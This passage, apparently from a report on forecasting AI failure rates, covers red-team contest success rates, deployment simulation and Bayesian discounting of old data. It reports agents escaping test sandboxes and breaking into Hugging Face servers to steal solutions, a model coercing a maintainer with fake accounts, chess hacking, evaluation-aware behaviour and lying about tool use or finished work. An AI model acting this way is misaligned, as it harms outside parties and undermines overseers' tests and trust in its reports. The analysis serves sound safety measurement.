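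The firm had already tested Argon in September on an earlier version of the test, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15 per cent. Comparing this with Carbon's 11 per cent would misleadingly suggest that guessing had fallen, because the questions changed in between. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains in its announcement of a new index that it removed public questions and ones that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected others. No fixed conversion factor would make the rates comparable, because the new version cut Argon's rate by almost three quarters but GPT-6 Astra's only from 51 to 50 per cent.

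The tendency can also change during a single model's training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one run of reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's output and training strengthens whatever scores well. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions tended more to do what the grader wanted. The run included no safety training, so released models may not change in the same way, but training a model for longer could by itself change its tendency.

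In an older test, Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36 per cent of runs, and the later o3 hacked it in 88 per cent. A prior for o3 centred on o1-preview's rate would also have been much too low.

### One model, two systems

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Mythos 5, available only to vetted partners who defend important software, and Claude Fable 5, available to everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that both have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers, which are filters that look for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

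On tests of cyber skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws), Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers catch. The same weights can therefore have different rates of cyber misuse, depending on whether the classifiers are in place. If Fable 5 had a million conversations without helping anyone carry out a serious attack, that would be weak evidence about Mythos 5, because Opus 4.8 would have answered most of the dangerous requests.

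The two forms also have different users. If misuse of Mythos 5 turned out to be rare, that could be partly because Anthropic had chosen its customers carefully. Jackson and colleagues recommend assessing the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the bare model. For failure data, this means recording the model's name, which safeguards were running, and who had access.

Safeguards can also change between model releases. Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic revised its system card to describe a changed safeguard against using the model to develop rival models. The company also found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its Claude app gives the model. Developers who use the model in their own products write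 their own instructions, so the improvement would not automatically reach their users.

Safeguards also vary widely in strength across the industry. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get 26 models to misbehave, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 tries for a 50 per cent chance of success against GPT-6.1 Terra and about six against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably need fewer.

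### From conversations to agents

Use is the easiest factor for outsiders to track. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's total weekly users at 1.2 billion. At a constant failure rate per user, the number of failures would have risen twelvefold without any model getting worse.

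The number of users is a crude measure of exposure, however, because one person can now have a model do far more work. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Carbon produced an average of 123,000 output tokens per task. A token is a piece of text, often about three quarters of a word, so this is roughly the length of a novel. If a log counts such a task as one conversation, just like a request for a recipe, failures per conversation will rise as people switch to agents, even if the risk of each action stays the same.

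Agents also meet situations that chatbots don't. A chatbot without file access can give bad advice about freeing up disk space, but it can't delete another team's work. A configuration error made the task in one of AISI's tests impossible. According to 茄子's report, the model kept looking for a solution and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. A chatbot given an impossible question would at worst have made up an answer.

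Ability has also risen quickly. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents on tasks done through a computer's command line, Argon completed 57 per cent of tasks. Google's previous model of that class, released more than seven months earlier, completed 4 per cent. Much of the skill at legitimate tasks carries over to harmful ones, since breaking into a server takes many of the same steps as administering one, but it is an imperfect guide to how well a model would do at harmful tasks.

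### Failures that chat data had no category for

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI can find and exploit real security flaws. OpenAI had made the models less inclined to refuse cyber tasks for the test. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* recounts that the models looked for a way out of their isolated environment instead of solving the problem. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, reached the open internet, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtained the test's solutions there. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack.

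Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

A record of chatbot failures from 2023 would have had categories for things like dangerous instructions, false statements and offensive language, but none for an agent breaking into another company's servers. The recorded conversations could not have led to a break-in by an agent, so the relevant exposure was zero and the old data provide no evidence that the rate of such break-ins is high or low. If an analyst instead counted them as zero failures in, say, a billion conversations, the recipe from the first section would give a tiny failure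 rate with unwarranted high confidence.

Jackson and colleagues make the related point that probabilistic risk assessment in general assumes analysts can list most kinds of failure in advance. Nuclear compilations already include failures such as a pump not starting, but new kinds of AI failure are still being identified, and each one starts with no past data.

### When the model suspects a test

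In an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI later replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When the testers told the model that its target was a real and unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested.

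The lower attack rate could mean that the newer models are safer, or that they behave better when they suspect a test. Suppose a model attacks at rate r₁ when it recognises a test and at rate r₂ when it doesn't, and it recognises a share w of the test runs. The measured rate is then

w · r₁ + (1 − w) · r₂

Suppose an old and a new model both attack in 2 per cent of the tests they recognise (r₁) and 10 per cent of those they don't (r₂). If the old model recognises 20 per cent of the tests, its measured rate is 8.4 per cent. If the new one recognises 80 per cent, its measured rate is 3.6 per cent. The measured rate has fallen by more than half, but both models would attack at the same rate in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

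Excluding runs in which a model mentions a test would not solve this. Anthropic's system card says that Mythos 5 is often aware of being evaluated, and that this awareness is "not always verbalized". Anthropic therefore also looks for it in the model's internal activity, and has tried suppressing it to see how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic also reports that awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in settings that resemble real use, which is another reason test results could differ from results in use.

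Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse, because an attack on a simulated company harms nobody. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been given reason to think their targets weren't real. In AISI's replay, telling Mythos 5 that the target was real made no difference, which suggests either that believing the target was simulated mattered little or that the model did not believe the testers. Test results from two generations are comparable only if both models suspect a test about equally often and react to the suspicion in the same way, and neither condition is easy to check.

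### Databases that count reports

Incident databases avoid this problem because they record what happened in real use. But they count reports, and nobody knows how much use those reports came from.

In June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents took steps that clearly went against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and tried to conceal something. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, a database of complaints users posted online, had 3,607 entries by July.

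The gap comes from how the two collect their cases. METR looks for documented and deliberate misconduct. Reward Hacking in the Wild gathers posts from programming sites such as GitHub and Hacker News and uses a language model to classify them. It describes the entries as "reports, not verified events", and rates 41 per cent of them as negligible, meaning no real damage, and 3.4 per cent, or 121 reports, as severe. The published total includes only reports that the language model classified with at least 90 per cent confidence, so a different cut-off would change the total even if agents behaved the same way.

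Neither project gives the number of tasks that agents carried out in the same period, so nobody can turn either count into a failure rate. The 121 severe reports could come from a million tasks or a billion. Even the number of failures depends on whether one counts incidents or agents. The break-in at Hugging Face was one incident involving some 700 agents, whose failures were not independent, like those of the nuclear plants that lost power in the 2003 blackout.

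The share of failures that end up in a database changes too. Someone has to notice the failure, think it worth reporting, and post it where the database's compilers look. After a summer of news about AI break-ins, users may report things they would once have ignored. But if AI agents spread from programmers to accountants and travel agents, a smaller share of their failures will reach GitHub. Even if incident reports had grown twelvefold along with OpenAI's users, the failure rate could have fallen while people reported failures more diligently, or risen while people came to accept failures and reported fewer of them.

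New laws require some incident reporting that used to depend on volunteers. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

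These duties should make companies report failures they would rather keep private, but the thresholds are high. Three of the four kinds of incident that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most cases in the two databases would not qualify. Under the European law, serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure.

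Neither law requires companies to publish how much people used the model, so a count of official reports will also lack a denominator. California's office will start publishing information in 2027, but only in anonymised and aggregated form, so outsiders will probably not be able to work out a rate for a particular model. The start of mandatory reporting also creates a break in the data, because an increase in reports after 2026 could simply reflect the new duty to report.

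### Releases outpace the record

Google released four models in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Argon appeared on 30 September, Carbon on 28 October, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app the same day, according to Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026). Argon and Carbon initially went only to selected users, so they had even less time to build a record with the general public.

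OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, and released GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks after that. Whether old data still apply depends heavily on whether a release is a new generation or a small update of the same model, and you can't tell which from the version number. A model can also become unavailable after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and a week later Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in an index update that nobody could currently use it.

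Investigating an incident can take longer than the time between model releases. METR's account of the July break-in at Hugging Face came out in August. AISI's analysis of its own July incident came out in October, after OpenAI had released and replaced GPT-6 Sol and Google had released Argon. These are among the most closely studied AI failures on record. An ordinary complaint first has to be found and classified, and by then the model may no longer be in use. If the complaint mentions only ChatGPT, whoever compiles the data may not be able to tell which model was responsible.

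Even instant reporting would not help with rare failures. Estimating a rate with a standard error of 22 per cent (1/√20) takes about 20 events. If a serious failure happens once a month, collecting 20 takes 20 months. A developer that releases a new model every seven weeks will have released about twelve in that time, with one or two failures each.

Tests can produce evidence about a new model much sooner than real use, which mostly yields evidence after a successor has replaced the model. Gray Swan published its cheating rate for Neon within two weeks of the model's release, because testers can create as many opportunities to cheat as they need. But test results depend on the choice of scenarios and on whether the model recognises them.

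## How well one model's failure rate predicts the next one's

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, compares forecasts of how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave with what the models did after release. One forecasting method assumed that each kind of failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The paper includes this method as a naive baseline, but an analyst who centres a prior on the old failure rate makes the same assumption. Overall, the baseline did about as well as the paper's own, far more elaborate method.

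### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. The developer replays past user conversations through an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model. Cut each one off after a user's message, discarding the old model's answer and everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
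3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another model grade every answer for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare.

A little notation shows how this differs from using the old failure rate. Let h be a point in a conversation where the model has to answer, D(h) the share of all answers that people request at such a point, and f(h) the probability that the model misbehaves there. The failure rate is then

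Σ D(h) · f(h)

summed over all h. An analyst who uses the old rate takes both D and f from the old model. Deployment simulation keeps the old D but measures f on the new model, so it keeps the old usage data and discards the old failure rates.

In an invented example, 2 per cent of requests ask for arithmetic. The old model misbehaves in 1 per cent of those and never elsewhere, which gives 20 failures per 100,000 answers. The new model misbehaves in 5 per cent of them. If the mix of requests stays the same, the new rate will be 100 per 100,000. The simulation would predict this rate before release, while using the old rate as the forecast would give a figure five times too low. If the share of arithmetic requests doubles, the true rate will be 200 per 100,000, and the simulation's estimate will also be too low, but only by a factor of two.

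### The forecasts

The study covers the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering, of four models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. They made one forecast per category for each of the three changes of model, 60 in total.

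The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered their main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

In the headline result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a failure rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent). These were the cases of harmful content, across all three releases, where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Over all categories, the figure was 84 per cent. The announcement *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the 92 per cent figure to the GPT-5.4 study, which supplied only four of the 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 of the 13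 right. In three of its six misses, it gave no direction because no model had failed any of the extremism prompts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures the error in predicted rates by dividing the larger of the forecast and the true rate by the smaller. The median error was 1.5, so for a failure that happens 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were more than ten times as large.

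### The old rate as a forecast

A median error of 1.5 is less impressive when compared with the same figure for the old rates. The table lists failures per 100,000 answers, with the categories that changed most at the top. The last two columns give the error factors for GPT-5.4, calculated from the rates that Williams and colleagues published.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of old rate | Error of simulation |
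|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 3.2 | 21 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
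| Falsely claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
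| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Claiming to have done work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The old rates also have a median error of about 1.5. Their worst error is about 5, compared with 21 for the simulation. The simulation came closer in only 11 of the 20 categories.

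Eleven categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5, seven by more than 2 and four by more than 3. The failure became more common in seven of the eleven, so the old rate would have understated the risk. The extremism figure for GPT-5.2 is based on only a handful of cases, so chance may account for part of that change. But chance can't explain the overall pattern. With samples of roughly 200,000 and 700,000 answers, about 12 of the 20 categories changed by more than sampling error would normally allow, and only one would be expected to do so by chance.

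An analyst who gave the old record full weight would therefore have been badly overconfident. GPT-5.2 lied about its tools 65 times per 100,000 answers, or about 130 times in a sample of about 200,000. With a prior of Gamma(130, 200,000), the analyst would have been 95 per cent sure that GPT-5.4's rate lay between about 54 and 77 per 100,000. The actual rate was 207. The invented example in the first section shows the same error.

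Adding the categories together hides most of the changes in individual categories. The total rises by only 20 per cent, from about 1,206 flags per 100,000 answers to about 1,444, because a few common failures that barely changed make up most of the total. A stable overall failure rate is therefore weak evidence that any particular failure is stable.

The correlation between forecasts and outcomes is also a weak test of the forecasts. It was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across all 60 forecasts, but most of it arises because some failures, such as fabricated facts, are far more common than others in every model. GPT-5.2's rates have a correlation of about 0.87 with GPT-5.4's, and the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 do hardly better, at 0.88.

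### Why the formal test favoured neither method

The researchers had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the old rates. To test it, they scored a forecast p against K failures in N answers with

−[K · ln(p) + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

The score is lower when the forecast makes the observed number of failures less surprising. On average, the simulation scored slightly worse than the old rates, and the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The forecasts made before the release had done no better (p = 0.64), and the improved April forecasts came closer but still fell short (p = 0.20). After seeing the outcomes, the team found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates look worse than they were.

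The score gives common failures the most weight. When a forecast is half the actual rate, the penalty is about a hundred times as large for a failure that is a hundred times as common. The old rates' advantage on fabricated facts was enough to decide the comparison, while extremism had almost no effect on it. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well old rates predict rare, serious failures.

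Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered, beating the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. But the change in a category is the old rate's error, so the researchers divided the categories by how badly the old rate had done. Any other method would tend to compare better with the old rate in the categories where the old rate was further off. Also, no one knows before release which categories will change. The result does show that the simulation can detect changes that the old rate can't, such as the threefold rise in lying about tools.

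### Older models and trends

Williams and colleagues list the rates of all four models for nine kinds of harmful content, so one can repeat the comparison for the earlier releases. The median change was a factor of 1.8 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, 1.3 from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and 1.4 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Across all 27 changes, the median was 1.5, and eight were larger than a factor of two. The largest was an 18-fold rise in the extremism rate with GPT-5.1, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, again based on very few cases.

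The average of GPT-5.4's three predecessors predicts its failure rates less accurately than GPT-5.2 alone. The median error is 1.7 for the average and 1.4 for GPT-5.2, and the average is worse in seven of the nine categories. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, which had become rarer with every release, the average is almost twice the true rate, while GPT-5.2's rate is only 16 per cent too high. The average did better for hate and extremism, where GPT-5.2 happened to have a lower rate than the models just before and after it.

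Projecting the trend would have predicted even less accurately. Across the nine categories, a rate kept moving in the same direction at the next release in only seven of 18 cases. The rate for hate, for example, went from 11 per 100,000 to 38, then 18, then 39. Some reversals are to be expected, since a rate that is high partly by chance tends to fall back, but these figures give no reason to expect a rate's next change to resemble its last.

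An analyst could also combine the two methods by multiplying the old model's actual rate by the change the simulation predicts. Errors common to both simulations would then cancel. Over these nine categories, this would have given a lower median error than the unchanged old rate for GPT-5.1 (1.5 instead of 1.8) and GPT-5.4 (about 1.25 instead of 1.4), but a higher one for GPT-5.2 (1.7 instead of 1.3).

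### Where the simulation goes wrong

The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, and the true rate was 35.2.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Both the model and the usage were then correct, so any remaining error had to come from the artificial environment, such as tools that behaved differently than in ChatGPT. The environment caused most of the largest errors. To isolate the effect of using old conversations, they then compared GPT-5.4's simulated rates on its own conversations with its simulated rates on GPT-5.2's conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5.

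Replacing one model's conversations with its successor's changed no category by more than about 2.5, while the failure rates changed by up to 5. This is the study's best evidence for keeping old usage data and discarding old failure rates. However, the comparison covers only two closely related models a few months apart, and it assumes a perfect environment that OpenAI has not yet built.

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so earlier failure data did not include it. In a retrospective test, an automated search of simulated answers would have found it before release. The conversations used in the test came from users of the previous model, but those users were already making the kind of request that triggers the behaviour. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in those ChatGPT releases, and it was fairly common, so the test provides little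 evidence of how well the search would find others.

Even a single model's failure rate varies while it is in use. For the median category, the researchers found more variation from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation could be due to chance or to OpenAI sometimes changing a model's standing instructions after release. If GPT-5's sample was spread evenly over its 14 weeks, each week had about 14,000 conversations, and a failure that happens 10 times in 100,000 would appear once or twice a week. Still, the researchers suspect they should have replayed only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from the whole period.

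### How quickly usage data age

Deployment simulation depends on old conversations, so it matters how fast they go out of date. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) dates the conversations to between April 2023 and May 2024, two to three years before the usage being forecast.

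Predicted failure rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. The difference is surprisingly small, given how much the use of AI changed between the two sets of conversations. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted, 64 per cent of the time, which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

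The two sets differ in more than age, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of ageing alone. WildChat's contributors knew others would read their chats and may have left out sensitive matters. About two thirds of the conversations Sheahan and Carroll used had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were just a single greeting. A private record of the same age might have given better predictions.

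However, the average hides the categories where usage has changed most. For six kinds of misbehaviour that they associate with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to work in the background, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times those of the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misaligned conduct, which includes these six, so the 37 may be measuring something else. Still, short chats from 2023 would plausibly be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it has tools.

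WildChat is mainly useful to outsiders, who can't see a company's private conversations. If a company published the previous model's failure rates, outsiders might not need to replay WildChat conversations. For GPT-5.4, the previous model's rates had an average error of about 1.8 (geometric mean), which is better than WildChat's 2.44, although the WildChat figure covers three models. An analyst deciding how much to discount old data could start from errors like these.

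### Changed measurements

OpenAI has since put such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, which made it possible to check them. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 in 100,000 of GPT-5.5's answers would violate the harassment policy. The first check failed because, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explained in July, the company had changed its simulation too much to fairly compare the earlier forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual rates.

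The same document forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the 56 published earlier for GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment between them, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from the change in measurement. An analyst who used the 56 as a prior for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been wrong by a factor of more than six, even if the two models behaved identically.

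To avoid this, OpenAI now simulates the old and the new model with the same method and reports the predicted change. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulations suggested 40 per cent more disallowed sexual content and about 40 per cent fewer bad responses on mental health, with little change on average. OpenAI checked the new simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5, and found a median error of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct.

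These forecasts cover the model's own answers. OpenAI expected GPT-5.5's failure rates to be lower in real use because other safeguards would stop some of the bad answers. A forecast for the deployed system would also need to estimate how many bad answers those safeguards stop.

### Agents and rare failures

For chat, replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 per cent of those simulated by replay and 99 to 100 per cent of ordinary tests.

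Agents are harder to simulate, because a new model with access to real files and servers might do the damage that the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. This simulator has access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past responses and read-only connections to some services. To test the simulations, the researchers asked a model to pick the real session from a pair containing one real and one simulated session. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them. A judge that could not tell the sessions apart would be wrong 50 per cent of the time.

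OpenAI used this method to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 in the company's own coding work. Its monitoring of real use then found increases of similar size. For the next model, OpenAI predicted a decrease. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 such actions in 54,218 replayed tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few cases, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. A prior centred on the previous model's rate would have been too low for GPT-5.6 Sol and, if the simulation is right, about twice the true rate for Astra.

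Astra's reasoning also showed signs of suspecting a test more often, in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions, which came from several models. When tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion were excluded, Astra still took about 57 per cent fewer serious actions, though some unspoken suspicion may remain.

OpenAI says it can't expect to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, replaying a million gives only a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and a 95 per cent chance would take about 30 million. New kinds of misaligned behaviour can be missed even when they are less rare. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tried to rule them out only above a rate of about 3 in 100,000, and they had to assume that their search would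 catch any that appeared at least ten times.

More conversations won't help predict failures such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, because they can't happen in ordinary chats. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would still work if models' capabilities changed suddenly.

The main study covers only one company's models, released over about seven months, and leaves out business customers, developers who build on the models, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Failure rates may well change more when a company trains a very different model, and differ even more between companies.

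### Waymo's pooled record

Self-driving cars have a much longer record than any AI model in the study. Waymo found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This record pools many versions of the software. Pooling is easier to justify here than for chatbots because the task changes less between versions. Each new version still has to take passengers through traffic without hitting anyone.

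But an analyst can't tell from a cumulative figure whether the crash rate held steady. Suppose the cars had 85 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the first 220 million miles, and their crash rate then doubled for the next 50 million. They would have had only 70 per cent fewer over those last 50 million miles, but still 82 per cent fewer over the whole record. To detect such a change, an analyst would need crash counts and mileage for each period or software version, and would have to allow for changes in where the cars drove.

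The record also provides little information about situations that rarely occur in it. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. The company said there had been no collisions or injuries. If so, these events would not have changed the injury-crash rate even if they had happened within the 270 million miles. The 82 per cent figure could therefore be correct without predicting how the cars would behave at a closed freeway.

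## Discounting old data and measuring its shelf life

A data window gives each old failure a weight of either one or zero. Failures of the previous AI model should probably get a weight in between, since that model is similar to its successor but not identical. Statisticians have several methods for giving old data partial weight, most of them developed for clinical trials. A company testing a new drug often has results from patients who took a placebo in earlier trials, called historical controls. If it can reuse those results, it can give fewer new patients a placebo. But the earlier patients may have been sicker or had different care, so the company shouldn't give their results as much weight as results from the new trial.

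### A fixed weight

The simplest method is the power prior, which comes from Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*. For a failure rate λ, it is

π(λ | D₀, w) ∝ L(λ | D₀)^w · π₀(λ)

Here D₀ is the old data, L is the probability of those data at each possible value of λ, and π₀ is what the analyst believed about λ before seeing them. The weight w lies between 0, which ignores the old data, and 1, which counts them in full.

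For failure counts, the exponent multiplies both the old failures and the old exposure by w. In the example from the first section, earlier models failed 50 times in 1,000,000 conversations. With a weight of 0.1, this counts as 5 failures in 100,000 conversations. The prior mean is still 5 per 100,000, but new data shifts the estimate more. After the new model's 4 failures in 20,000 conversations, the estimate is 9/120,000, or 7.5 per 100,000. At full weight it would be 5.3, and the true rate is 20.

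*Bayesian methods in clinical trials* used a power prior to carry the results of one American cancer trial, E1684, into the analysis of a later one, E1690. Power priors can also be used in platform trials, which test multiple treatments over several years and can reuse control patients who joined before a given treatment was added. According to *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, choosing the weight given to the old data is essential but often difficult. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* calls this the main criticism of the method.

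An analyst can instead try to learn the weight from the data. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) treats the weight as another unknown, so the old data count for less if the new data conflict with them. But the analyst can learn very little about the right weight from a handful of failures. Suppose the analyst in the 50-failure example starts by considering every weight from 0 to 1 equally likely, for an average of 0.50. If the new model then fails four times as often as the old record predicted, the average falls only to about 0.46.

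### A prior that can let go of the past

The robust mixture prior, which Schmidli and colleagues proposed in 2014, gives the analyst a second option in case the old data turn out to be wrong. In the form given by *hdbayes* (2025), it combines a prior based on the old data with a vague one:

π(λ) = w · π_old(λ) + (1 − w) · π_vague(λ)

*Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) interprets w as the probability that the new trial is exchangeable with the old ones. New data update this probability. If m_old and m_vague are the probabilities that the two parts gave to the new data, the weight becomes

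w · m_old / [w · m_old + (1 − w) · m_vague]

*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) works through an example from a trial of the antibody secukinumab. The trial's statisticians condensed results from 179 placebo patients in eight earlier trials into a Beta(11, 32) prior for the share of patients who respond to a placebo. This historical prior counts as only 43 patients because the statisticians allowed for differences between trials. In the actual trial, one of six placebo patients responded, which is consistent with the prior. If four had responded, the probability of that result would have been 0.043 under the historical prior and 0.143 under a uniform prior. For an analyst who had started with equal weights on the two priors, the historical prior's weight would fall to 23 per cent. The estimated response rate would be about 55 per cent, compared with 31 per cent using the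 historical prior alone.

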